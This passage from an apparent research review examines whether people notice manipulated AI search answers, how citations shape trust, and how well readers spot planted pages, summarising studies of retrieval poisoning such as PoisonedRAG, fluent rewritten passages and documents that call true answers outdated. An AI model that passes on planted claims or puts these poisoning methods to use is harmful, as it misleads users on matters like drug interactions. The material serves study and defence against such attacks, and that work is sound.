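When Chen and colleagues asked the same controversial questions twice of a system that had not been attacked, the stance of the answer shifted in 7% to 10% of cases, depending on the model. A user who asked again to check for bias would therefore sometimes get a conflicting answer, and might suspect manipulation where there was none.

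*The Illusion of Choice* reports both a detection rate and a false alarm rate, while *DiscourseFlip* reports only one of the two. After a disclosure about manipulation, 60% of the people who had used the manipulated system recognised it, and the false alarm rate was 30%. People could therefore tell manipulated from neutral systems better than chance, but not by much, even though they knew manipulation was possible.

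### How often a suspicion would be right

Those two rates make it possible to work out what a suspicion is worth. Let *h* be the hit rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *p* the share of answers that are manipulated. Then

share of suspicions that are right = (*h* × *p*) / (*h* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

With *h* at 60% and *f* at 30%, the results for 1,000 answers are as follows.

| Manipulated answers | Manipulated and suspected | Clean but suspected | Suspicions that are right | Unsuspected answers that are manipulated |
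|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 6 | 297 | 2% | 0.6% |
| 100 (10%) | 60 | 270 | 18% | 6% |
| 500 (50%) | 300 | 150 | 67% | 36% |

People are twice as likely to suspect a manipulated answer as an unmanipulated one, so a suspicion doubles the odds that an answer is manipulated. If the odds start at 1 to 99, they become 2 to 99, and the suspicion is still almost certainly wrong. In an experiment where half the participants use a manipulated system, the same people's suspicions would be right far more often than in daily life.

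Nobody knows the value of *p* for AI answers overall, and it surely varies by subject. Podqi's counts of risky shopping sites give a rough estimate for shopping. If every answer that showed such a site counted as manipulated, a shopper's suspicion would be right about 8% of the time with Gemini, where the rate was 4%, and 26% of the time with Perplexity, where it was 15%.

The calculation assumes that the 60% and the 30% come from the same question, asked of users of the manipulated system and users of the neutral one. It also assumes that both rates stay the same when manipulation is rare, but they probably wouldn't. People who rarely see a manipulated answer are likely to stop looking for manipulation, which would reduce both false alarms and correct detections.

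A suspicion that is right 2% of the time can still be worth acting on. The man with the Dravolin question can check by calling a pharmacist, and he might avoid serious harm. Someone choosing a restaurant has little reason to spend ten minutes on research for the same 2% chance.

Having AI agents check answers in place of users would not solve this. In *The Illusion of Choice*, agents wrongly flagged 48% of clean answers. If 10 of 1,000 answers were manipulated and an agent caught all 10, it would also flag about 475 clean ones, so its warnings, too, would be right only 2% of the time. Chen and colleagues and Gong and colleagues tested software filters against their own attacks. These filters check the documents instead of the finished answer, but they did not reliably stop the attacks.

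### Changing a decision afterwards

Recognising manipulation helps only if people then reconsider. In *The Illusion of Choice*, 40% of humans corrected their initial decision after new evidence, compared with 93% of agents. These decisions had right answers, so sticking with a wrong one had a downside.

The book experiment shows a milder version of the same reluctance. After choosing a book, people could keep it or take a dollar instead, and between 30% and 39% kept it. Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books the system had promoted and offered the choice again. In the conditions with a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, so most people who had kept it the first time kept it again.

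Keeping a promoted book isn't necessarily irrational. The software chose the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse than the others, and a reader who had come to like the sound of one lost nothing by keeping it. A biased answer about a drug interaction is different because the claim that persuaded the reader is false. Chen and colleagues told participants about the attack afterwards and offered them the clean answers, but they don't report collecting opinion ratings again to see whether the effect wore off.

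The agents' greater willingness to change course (93%, against 40% for humans) helps only when the new evidence is reliable. Passage D also looks like new evidence, and an agent that readily accepts whatever it read last could replace a correct answer with a planted one. The experiment gave agents new evidence that should have changed their decision, but a fuller test would also include evidence that should leave it unchanged.

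Missing an attack can also make people less careful next time. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, participants who hadn't noticed anything thought three tasks had gone smoothly, and they often trusted AI agents more than before. Someone who acts on a biased answer and sees no harm gets the same false reassurance. If the answer recommends a supplement that slowly raises the level of a drug in the blood, the harm may take a while to appear.

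### The missing comparison with citations

None of these teams reports an experiment that varied both the manipulation and the display of citations. This is a large gap, because links are the main way a web-connected AI system lets readers check an answer.

In one task in the experiment by Li and colleagues, people asked a web-search agent a complex question and wanted an answer with cited sources. The attack used a fake citation that carried hidden instructions. Under the general disclaimer, the noticing rate was 9.8%, close to the 8.6% across all tasks. There was no sign that the citations helped, but the experiment had no version of the task without them, and the other tasks differ in too many ways to serve as a comparison.

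A proper test would need at least four groups. Two would read an honest answer about Dravolin and marrowleaf, one with links and one without. The other two would read the biased answer, again with and without links. Everyone would answer the same question about whether the text seemed manipulated. Some people in the groups with links should be able to open them.

Leaving out any of the four groups could give a misleading result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers without links flag 30% of biased answers and 20% of honest ones, while readers with links flag 20% and 10%. Researchers who tested only biased answers would conclude that links make people easier to fool, while those who tested only honest answers would conclude that links prevent needless suspicion. Researchers with all four groups would see that links made readers less suspicious of both kinds of answer, and that the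 gap between the two stayed at 10 percentage points.

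## Do citations make people check an answer, or just trust it?

Citations mostly lead people to trust an answer rather than check it. In the experiments so far, most people never opened the links. Adding links to an AI answer still raised trust a little, and trust stayed somewhat higher even when the links were bad.

These experiments used honest, random or broken links. None used a hostile link, meaning one to a page planted to support a false claim. The results show how people react to a link beside an answer, but they can't directly show how the man with the Dravolin question would react to the link to passage D.

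### What a link does to trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own in March 2024. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, which appeared only as small numbers. Hovering over a number showed a web address. Some participants got addresses from a Google search for the content of the answer, while others got addresses drawn at random from other people's questions. All participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

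People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

Random and valid citations look identical until someone hovers over them, which people did for only about 10% of cited answers. Those few checks could still help explain the gap in trust between the two, because each participant got the same kind of citation throughout, and 42% of those who saw citations hovered at least once. Someone who found one irrelevant address may well have trusted later answers less. When people hovered over random citations, average trust was 7.55, statistically indistinguishable from the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

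So a quick look at the address may have been enough to cancel the benefit of a random citation. The same look wouldn't work on passage D, because the address of a supplement review site seems reasonable beside a claim about a supplement.

The results for zero, one and five citations are also less certain than the published significance levels imply, because the analysis treats about 3,040 ratings as independent even though each person supplied about ten of them.

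*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with hypotheses and analysis registered in advance. The researchers showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI answers to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. One group saw only the answers, another saw them with clickable links, and other groups saw them with different additions. The trust score is the average of five ratings, each on a seven-point scale.

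| Change to the answer | Effect on trust | Effect on willingness to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding links | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| Swapping one valid link for a bad one | −0.021 (not significant) | −0.008 (not significant) |
| Adding coloured confidence marks | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| Showing only the low-confidence marks instead of both kinds | −0.338 | −0.490 |

Links have a real but small effect. A gain of 0.091 is about 1.5% of the scale's range, which won't persuade many sceptics.

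Li and Aral found that one bad link among good ones does little harm to trust in an answer. They replaced a single link in each altered answer and left the others alone. In five of the seven questions used for this test, the new link was broken, and in the other two it led to an irrelevant page. This has become the best-known result of the experiment, but Li and Aral state it more broadly in the paper's summary, where they write that links increase trust even when they are incorrect or hallucinated. The experiment doesn't show that an answer with only bad links would earn as much trust as a properly sourced one.

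Another of the three questions asked about government policy to fight inflation. Google's AI had recommended some measures that fight deflation, such as cutting taxes and raising spending, and had cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Li and Aral left the answer and its links unchanged, so this case was closer to a real failure. Adding the links still significantly raised trust in the answer. For the vaccine question, where the answer also misstated its source, links made no significant difference to trust.

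The confidence marks were meant to show people which statements to rely on. Green marked statements for which Google had found similar content online, and orange marked those for which it had found conflicting content or none. Li and Aral conclude that the marks lower trust whether confidence is high or low. But no group saw only green marks; people saw either both colours or only orange, and trust was much lower with only orange. If a third to a half of the marked answers were orange-only, the difference between the two versions would account for most of the average drop in trust. The experiment provides good evidence that warnings lower trust, but very little about the effect of high-confidence marks alone.

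On the public site Search Arena, people compare two answers from AI systems that search the web and pick the one they prefer. According to *Search Arena* (2025), they favoured answers with more citations. Citations that were irrelevant to the claim helped an answer almost as much (coefficient of 0.27) as those that supported it (0.29), and citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

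This seems to conflict with Ding and colleagues' finding that five citations had no more effect than one, but the two studies measured different things. Search Arena users vote between two whole answers, and an answer with many citations may also be better researched. Ding and colleagues added citations to finished answers, so the number of citations was unrelated to the quality of the text.

Some readers do distinguish good citations from bad ones. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a similar site for questions about scientific literature, reports that its users clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. The number of citations also swayed them less than it did Search Arena's users. People who ask about scientific papers probably intend to read some of them, so they have a reason to care where a link goes.

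### How often people look

Ding and colleagues recorded 1,976 answers with at least one citation, and people checked 193 of them (9.8%) by hovering over a citation number to see the source's address. Checking didn't require opening the page, so the share of answers for which people read a source must have been lower.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, counted how often 12 undergraduates hovered over and clicked the references in chatbot answers. The students used nine chatbots, in the versions available in July 2025, to answer questions such as why leaves change colour in the fall. They had to study each answer and judge its accuracy, but nobody mentioned the references to them. Hover and click rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5, even with chatbots whose references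 were poor.

Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots, and a reader who was satisfied with an answer may not have believed all of it. The low rates of checking are still informative because the students' whole task was to judge accuracy. People who ask an ordinary question without being told to judge the answer would probably check less.

Browsing records show that people rarely click the links in AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults who let an app track it in March 2025. They made 68,879 Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there wasn't.

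The 1% is probably a slight undercount, because Pew collected only the first three links in each summary and reran the searches in April, by which time some summaries may have changed. The drop from 15% to 8% doesn't show that summaries stop people from clicking, because summaries appear more often for questions and long searches, where people may only want a quick answer.

In surveys, people report clicking through to sources much more often. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, which covers six countries, 33% of people who had recently seen an AI search answer said they always or often clicked through to its sources, 37% said they sometimes did, and 28% said they rarely or never did.

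In the institute's follow-up, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to news sources, as Press Gazette reported. Among all respondents in the 27 markets, the figure was only 4%, which looks like a collapse, but only 9% of them use chatbots for news at all. In a UK survey that Ipsos ran for an association of publishers, a lower share, one in four ChatGPT users, said they click through to links (Reeves, *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, 2026).

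| Source | What counts as checking | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Clicking a link in Google's AI summary (tracked) | 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Hovering over a citation (tracked) | 10% of cited answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicking a reference in ChatGPT (tracked) | About 12% |
| Reeves | Saying that one clicks through from ChatGPT | 25% of users |
| Reuters Institute | Saying that one always or often clicks through from AI search answers | 33% of people who saw one |
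| Press Gazette | Saying that one always or often clicks through from chatbots to news | 42% of people who use them for news |

The rows measure different things, but every tracked rate is well below the self-reported ones. The Reuters Institute describes its 2025 results as broadly in line with tracking data, which is hard to accept. If a third of people always or often clicked through, the tracked rate for AI summaries should be many times higher than 1%, even allowing for differences between the countries and samples.

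Survey questions about checking in general also give inconsistent results. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US users of AI. Only 14 (1.4%) said they always verified answers, 39 said they never did, and nearly everyone else fell in between. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that 38% of its participants always verify what they are told and 11% never do. The gap between 1.4% and 38% probably reflects differences in the questions and samples more than differences in behaviour.

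A low clicking rate isn't a failure in itself, because many searches are about things like opening hours or film titles, where a wrong answer does little harm. Ideally, people would check the few answers that matter, but average rates can't show whether they do. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 39% gave high stakes as a reason for double-checking. But in an eight-person interview study by the same team, one participant said she would click on a source but probably wouldn't want to do the extra work if she were in a rush.

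### Does checking lower trust, or does doubt lead to checking?

Ding and colleagues found that people who checked a citation rated the answer lower. This is a correlation, and at least three explanations fit it. In their summary, they describe the result as a decrease in trust "when participants checked the citations", which could suggest that checking caused the decrease.

People may have hovered because they already doubted the answer, which is how the researchers interpret the result. They may also have lost trust after seeing an irrelevant address. Or certain questions may have caused both the doubt and the hovering, since an answer on an obscure subject is harder to believe and gives people more reason to look. The analysis adjusted for whether the citations were random, but it can't show whether the doubt or the hovering came first. An experiment could settle this by choosing at random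 who has to open the link and comparing their ratings with everyone else's.

In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked through to the sources, compared with 20% of those who distrusted the answers. The institute suggests that people may use the links to learn more rather than to verify, or that those who click may come to trust the answers because the sources match.

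Both patterns could be true at once. The survey asked about general habits, and people who like AI answers have more reason to explore the links than people who ignore the answers. Ding and colleagues looked at single answers, and people who like AI answers might check only the occasional one that looks wrong.

Li and Aral also report that people with more trust clicked more and spent less time on each answer, but this is weak evidence of whether people check answers. They counted every click on the page, including clicks on the rating questions, and most of the groups in that analysis had no source links to click.

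In real conversations, web links in chatbot answers are associated with more questioning from users. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify users' replies in 489,283 chatbot exchanges from two public collections. When an answer contained a web address, users were more likely to ask for evidence (a ratio of 1.73) or dispute the answer (1.86), compared with carrying on.

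Scrutiny may lead to links rather than the other way around, because a user who has just demanded a source is likely to get a link in the next answer and may then go on arguing. The records also don't show whether anybody clicked the links.

Biswas and Lin also found that 32% of the answers users engaged with appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while 1.3% contained a visible web address. The 1.3% figure understates what users saw on screen, because the collections often lose the links. Perplexity routinely shows sources, yet only 0.5% of its recorded answers contain an address. Still, wording such as "studies show" can make an answer sound authoritative without giving the reader a source to open. The Dravolin answer both mentions recent studies and links to D.

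### Endorsement, invitation or substitute

Researchers disagree about why a link raises trust. One explanation is social proof, a term from social psychology for people's tendency to take others' approval as a sign that something is right. On this view, a link works as an endorsement because someone other than the chatbot has published the claim.

Another explanation starts from the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust, in which trusting someone means not monitoring them. A link makes monitoring possible, and readers may find that reassuring even if they never click it.

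Readers may instead treat the link as a substitute for checking, because they assume the system has already checked. One interviewee told Warren and colleagues that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, a participant who didn't verify answers explained, "I trust that the information was taken from valid Google sources".

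If links work as endorsements, five should reassure people more than one. The votes on Search Arena suggest that they do, but Ding and colleagues did not find this effect. If being able to check is enough to reassure people, one link should work almost as well as five, and its quality shouldn't matter until somebody looks at it. The results of Ding and colleagues fit this second explanation better.

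If links replace checking, people who see them should do less checking of other kinds, such as running their own search or asking an expert. Neither trust experiment could test this properly. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, the groups could not be compared because participants who saw no citations had nothing to hover over. Li and Aral recorded time and found that people spent about six seconds longer on each answer when it had links, which counts against the idea that links simply make people hurry. But most of that extra time came in the first three answers, so the effect may not hold for regular users of AI search, who have seen many more.

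Calling a pharmacist is the check most likely to protect the man with the Dravolin question. It matters most whether seeing two links makes him less likely to call, and none of these studies measured anything like that.

Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults an example of a chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, and the results are somewhat reassuring. People were sceptical of the medical answers whatever signs of sources or confidence appeared beside them. On all three topics, those signs had only small effects on how people judged the chatbot. The effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right, but readers of a planted answer are usually not told that it is wrong.

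### Choosing the better of two answers

Trust is a problem only when the answer is bad, so links would be useful if they raised trust only in good answers. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested whether information about sources helps people choose the better of two answers.

In one study, 21 crowd workers saw pairs of answers in which one was better by design. They said which they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with an explanation added. The explanation was either the passages behind the answer, links from each statement to its source, or a note on what the answer left out. Each kind was used in 100 of the 300 comparisons.

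Without explanations, the workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of the 300 comparisons. With explanations, they did so in 165. In 69 comparisons, they switched from trusting the worse answer more to trusting the better one more. Showing the passages behind the answer led to 23 of those switches, and linking each statement to its source led to 27.

That is a useful improvement, but the test made the choice much easier than it would be in real life. For the two explanations about sources, the worse answer came from the model's memory alone and was labelled as having no traceable source. A worker could pick the right answer just by avoiding the one with that warning. Six of the 21 workers did the full set of tasks, so they supplied 60% of the judgements.

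A manipulated answer has sources. Suppose the man compared the biased Dravolin answer, which links to D, with a correct warning that another model had written from memory. If he followed the rule the workers learned, to prefer the answer with a source, he would choose the dangerous answer.

Even in this favourable setting, sources didn't sway every worker. Some preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice, and some dismissed citations on subjective questions, such as which Marvel film is best. An attacker can easily make a planted page clear and practical, since they have only one claim to make.

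### The few who do check

The best argument for citations is that a few people checking them can protect everyone else. If thousands of people see the same claim and a handful follow the link, one of them may spot a problem and report it. According to The Decoder, Google made a simpler version of this argument in a legal dispute over its AI Overviews, saying that people can verify the sources themselves.

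How well this works depends on the number of readers. Let *c* be the share of readers who open the link, *n* the share of those who notice something wrong, and *r* the share of those who report it. With *N* readers acting independently,

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *c* × *n* × *r*)^*N*.

Pew's tracking suggests that about 1% of readers open a cited page (*c*). Nobody has measured how often people notice or report a problem on a planted page, so this example assumes that one in ten of those who open the page notices the problem and one in ten of those reports it. With 1,000 readers, the chance that at least one reports it is then about 10%. With 10,000 it is 63%, and with 100,000 a report is almost certain.

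The argument is therefore stronger for popular questions than for obscure ones, where little else has been written and planted pages do best. Perhaps a few hundred people a year would ask about Dravolin and marrowleaf, for example. A report also has to reach someone who will act on it before the attacker posts another page. The vendor that Liu and colleagues hired could post one within minutes.

AI answers are harder to correct than newspapers or encyclopedias. As Li and Aral point out, every generated response is unique, so a correction to one person's answer doesn't automatically reach the next person. Reporting the source page works better than reporting the answer, because many differently worded answers may rely on the same page. Readers need a link to do this, since without one, even a reader who knew the claim was false wouldn't know which page it came from.

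Critics doubt that citations are a reliable safeguard. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) repeats the objection that a model that can make a mistake in its answer can make the same kind of mistake in its citation. Its discussion describes citations and small-print disclaimers as ways to gloss over the fact that these systems will make errors. When a page has been planted, even a correct citation can lead to manipulated content, so the citation's value depends on whether the few users who follow the link notice anything wrong with the page.

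Researchers, regulators and companies can use the links too. Tang and colleagues could measure how often Chinese assistants relied on a network of paid articles because the assistants listed the pages they cited. A researcher or regulator can check thousands of links with software, and a drug company can watch for new pages about its own product. They can do this on behalf of people who never click a link, as long as the assistants keep showing their sources.

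## Do people who read the source notice what is wrong?

Readers can catch an AI's mistake when an honest page contradicts the answer, but a planted page agrees with the answer it led to. Most experiments on reading sources have used honest pages.

### When the source is honest and the answer is wrong

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictitious AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Each answer had a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to run their own searches.

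Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered incorrectly after seeing a wrong AI answer had accepted the AI's answer, which researchers call overreliance.

| What came with the AI's answer | Got it right when the AI was right | Accepted the answer when the AI was wrong | Time spent when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 0.9 minutes |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 1.1 minutes |
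| Links | 73% | 68% | 1.4 minutes |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 1.4 minutes |

Links helped people with both right and wrong answers, while explanations made people more likely to accept any answer. Commercial AI systems nearly always explain their answers, so the drop from 83% to 77% is probably the more realistic measure of how much links help. Adding both an explanation and links to an answer hardly changed overreliance.

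The figures in the table are high partly because the questions were hard. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly, and participants found the wrong answers more plausible than the right ones. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the figures themselves.

When links were available, people opened one only 26% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't open one and 19.5% when there were no links. People who opened a link also spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes, compared with 1.1). Because people chose whether to click, part of the 13-point gap may reflect who clicked rather than what they read.

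Even so, people who opened a link still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. The three links were picked at random from a longer list, so the fact people needed may have been hard to find on the pages or missing from them. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people used ChatGPT and thought aloud. When ChatGPT was wrong and they checked its sources, they ended up with the right answer in seven cases and kept the wrong one in four. One participant accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board until a source showed that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

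Reading the source helps people notice errors much more when they have to read it and it definitely contains the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles on wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the answers were plausible falsehoods the researchers had prepared. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by another AI model. The researchers excluded people who mostly ignored the material they were given.

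| What people could consult | Time per answer | Judged correctly | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 83% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 41% | 2% |

The last two columns follow from the published averages. Let *a* be the share of answers that people accepted and *c* the share they judged correctly. Accepting a right answer adds to both, accepting a wrong one adds only to *a*, and rejecting a wrong one adds only to *c*. If exactly 30% of the answers are wrong, then

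share of wrong answers accepted = (*a* − *c* + 0.3) / 0.6.

People who saw AI explanations accepted 86.5% of answers and judged 80.8% correctly. Since 70% of the answers were right, they must have accepted about 59% of the wrong ones and caught 41%. Irons and colleagues also tested error detection directly and found that the explanation group caught significantly fewer errors than the other groups. Its overall accuracy looks respectable only because most answers were right, so even accepting every answer would have scored 70%.

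Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed it to justify the answer it was given. It sometimes objected to a false answer anyway, but otherwise participants read a fluent argument for that answer and believed it was a second opinion. A planted page puts its readers in a similar position. In this experiment, participants who read the explanations caught only about half as many errors as those who had the article itself.

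The three passages are a good compromise for simple facts, since they saved 13 seconds per answer with no clear loss of accuracy. When answers summarised or combined several points, people did somewhat better with the full article, though the difference could be due to chance.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested whether it matters who runs the search. They asked 560 US adults to each rate the accuracy of nine AI answers on a scale of 1 to 5. For a question about what happens if you swallow gum, the true answer was that it normally passes through the body. A subtly wrong version added that gum often blocks the intestines, and in an absurd version it wraps around the organs and causes an urge to tell jokes.

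About a third of the participants saw only the answers. Another third also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for the question. The rest had to run a search themselves, starting from a prewritten query they could change.

| What people had | Rating of true answers | Rating of subtly wrong answers | Rating of absurd answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Three search results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
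| Their own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search lowered the ratings of wrong answers by similar amounts, about 0.25 to 0.4 points. Only people's own searches raised the ratings of true answers. Subtly wrong answers still scored about 3.4, above the middle of the scale, even though nine in ten sets of search results contained a correct answer. The experiment measured ratings rather than accept-or-reject decisions, so it can't be compared with the other two experiments on the share of errors people caught.

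People who had searched for themselves also felt the most confident in their judgements. Their confidence was mostly justified here, because the search results were usually right.

### When somebody wrote the source to deceive

None of those experiments showed people a page written to mislead them. In *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026), 10 annotators with experience in language-technology research scored 600 documents from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence, apparent plausibility and suspiciousness. Of these documents, 450 were manipulated. Qian counted a document as flagged if its combined suspiciousness score was at least 4.

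The manipulated documents came from three attacks. The first, an older method by Zhong and colleagues, swaps words to raise a text's ranking without trying to keep it readable. The second is *PoisonedRAG*. The third, Qian's own, edits a genuine passage on the topic while keeping it readable, and adds a sentence with the false claim in the same style.

| Type of document | Fluency | Suspiciousness | Flagged |
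|---|---|---|---|
| Word-swapping attack | 1.87 | 4.24 | 83% |
| *PoisonedRAG* attack | 2.83 | 3.58 | 57% |
| Fluent attack | 4.03 | 1.94 | 15% |
| Clean | 4.52 | 1.42 | 7% |

People with relevant expertise missed 85% of the fluent documents. Attackers can write this fluently without losing effectiveness. In Qian's tests on one dataset, a model endorsed the false answer 57% of the time with the fluent documents, compared with 48% with the *PoisonedRAG* documents and 38% with the word-swapped ones.

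Annotators flagged 22 of the 150 fluent documents and 11 of the 150 clean ones. If they flagged both kinds at the same underlying rate, a gap at least this large would still appear about 6% of the time (p ≈ 0.064). That is slightly above the usual 5% cutoff, so chance remains a possible explanation.

With only 150 fluent and 150 clean documents, the results are compatible with a true gap of anything from about zero to 15 percentage points. The same rates in twice as many documents would have made the difference clearly significant. The fluent documents also scored a little worse than the clean ones on all four scales. The results therefore don't prove that people can't tell the two kinds apart, as Qian also warns.

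If the gap is real, a flag doubles the odds that a document is manipulated, as a person's suspicion did in *The Illusion of Choice*. Most flags would still be wrong where manipulation is rare.

The plausibility scale measured whether a passage sounded factual, and explicitly not whether its claim was true. The annotators also judged only short texts, whereas a reader on the web sees the site's name, author and advertisements, any of which might arouse suspicion. But few readers know as much about machine-written text as these annotators did, and most people looking up a supplement aren't rating pages for suspiciousness.

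In a small additional study, Qian asked three volunteers who had edited Wikipedia whether passages formatted as Wikipedia paragraphs would survive a first review of new pages. They thought 78% of the 50 fluent passages would, compared with 34% of the *PoisonedRAG* passages and 12% of the word-swapped ones. The volunteers saw no clean passages, so we can't tell how many genuine paragraphs they would have rejected. Real reviewers can also check who made an edit and what else that account has done, and other editors may catch what the first reviewer missed. The study gives some evidence that the fluent passages sound right to editors, but little evidence about whether they would last on Wikipedia.

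In *The RAG Paradox*, Choi and colleagues instead produced natural-sounding text by having a language model write whole documents that present a false answer as current and the true one as outdated. The maker of the Oura Ring, a wearable health tracker, states in its shop that customers can pay for most of its products from US health savings accounts. One planted document claimed that the tax authority had revised its guidelines in 2024 to exclude the ring, and Perplexity then told users that the ring was no longer eligible.

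In a small test, the researchers published such documents on real websites. Perplexity and ChatGPT had answered all ten product questions correctly beforehand. Afterwards, Perplexity got 30% right and ChatGPT 90%. On ten everyday questions, such as whether foreigners can get a library card in the US, Perplexity got 50% right and ChatGPT 90%. These are among the few results for planted claims that compete with true information on the live web, but each is based on only ten questions.

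GPT-4, rather than a person, rated how natural the documents seemed. It gave the highest average scores to the documents by Choi and colleagues. In an example about a medical exam question, it gave theirs 5 out of 5 and documents from three older attacks 1 or 2. A language model may well give higher scores to prose written by other language models, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings can be subjective and inconsistent. Qian's annotators rated a different attack, but their ratings are better evidence of what human readers notice.

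### Why clues in the text fail

GPT-4 explained its low scores by pointing to the kinds of flaws a human reader would notice too. One document began with an exact copy of the user's question, another looked like a fragment of a longer text with no context, and a third had awkward, repetitive phrasing.

The cruder attacks make a document rank well by copying the question or forcing in words that the search software scores highly, and these flaws in wording are a side effect. Once a language model can achieve a similar ranking in readable prose, the flaws mostly disappear, even though the claim is still false.

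Honest pages can have the same flaws. People often begin a forum post with the question they want answered, so Choi and colleagues told GPT-4 not to penalise a repeated question if it fitted the context. In the Dravolin example, the patient who wrote about feeling dizzy (passage E) may well have written less fluently than the marrowleaf seller, in which case a reader who judged by style would trust the seller more.

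Contradictions are a better clue, because a text that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere. Three of the wrong explanations that Kim and colleagues used contained one. For example, one explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. People got the right answer 30% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 17% when it was consistent. Most people therefore still accepted the wrong answer despite the contradiction, and an attacker can remove contradictions before publishing a page.

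Checking whether the source supports the answer doesn't help either. In the experiments with unmanipulated sources, people caught errors because the article or search result contradicted the AI. One participant in the experiment by Kim and colleagues explained, "I trusted the information in the links more than I trusted Theta's answer." That rule is sensible when the linked pages haven't been manipulated. But a planted page agrees with the answer, so the rule gives the reader no reason to object, and a reader who doubted the answer might stop doubting it after opening the link.

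### Looking beyond the page

A reader can also leave the page and check what others say about its publisher or its claim, which media literacy teachers call lateral reading. This can work against planted text, even when it is well written, because an attacker who controls one page doesn't control what a regulator publishes.

People say they check the sources of AI answers. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, the most common ways of verifying an AI answer were looking for more information online, reviewing the AI's own sources and seeing what other people had said about the topic. The least common were asking the AI how confident it was and comparing several chatbots. These self-reports probably overstate what people do.

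The closest thing to a test comes from the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, in which one group searched for information about the claim and became more sceptical of false answers and more accepting of true ones. The researchers required this group to search, so the result shows what searching can do rather than how often people would choose to do it. The experiment also covered only half of lateral reading, because participants did not have to look up a source's reputation.

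In that experiment, results supplied alongside the AI answer exposed errors about as well as people's own searches did. That may not hold under an attack. The supplied results came straight from Google and weren't used to write the answer. But if an AI system shows the passages it used for a manipulated answer, the planted one may be among them. A separate search may turn up other pages, especially if the reader words the query differently.

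In their review of earlier work, Nahar and colleagues describe mixed results from research on news. In one study, people who looked up related information judged headlines more accurately than those who didn't. But a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Aslett and colleagues found that searching online to evaluate misinformation can make people believe it more. This can happen when the search results repeat the falsehood.

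An attacker can create the appearance of agreement by posting on several sites, as the vendor that Liu and colleagues hired did. A reader who searched for the imaging technique it promoted would have found several sites that seemed to agree. Counting sites is therefore a weak check, and it is better to ask whether any of the sources had a way of knowing, as a regulator that reviewed the drug or a laboratory that ran a trial would. Elliott's experience shows that this can be hard even for a professional fact-checker.

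The word "outdated" in a planted page also gives readers a reason to dismiss the correct information when they find it elsewhere. Someone who had read the planted text about the Oura Ring might find the maker's shop page and assume that the shop hadn't caught up with the new rules. To settle the matter, the reader would have to look for the supposed change on the tax authority's website.

### Checking the Dravolin answer

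The man who asked about Dravolin sees two links, one to the health encyclopedia (C) and one to the supplement review site (D). Suppose he is unusually careful and opens both.

Page C correctly describes marrowleaf as a sleep supplement, as the answer does. This match may make him trust the rest of the answer more, although it doesn't show whether the supplement is safe with his tablets.

He then opens D and can check it in several ways.

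| Check | What he finds | Does it expose the false claim? |
|---|---|---|
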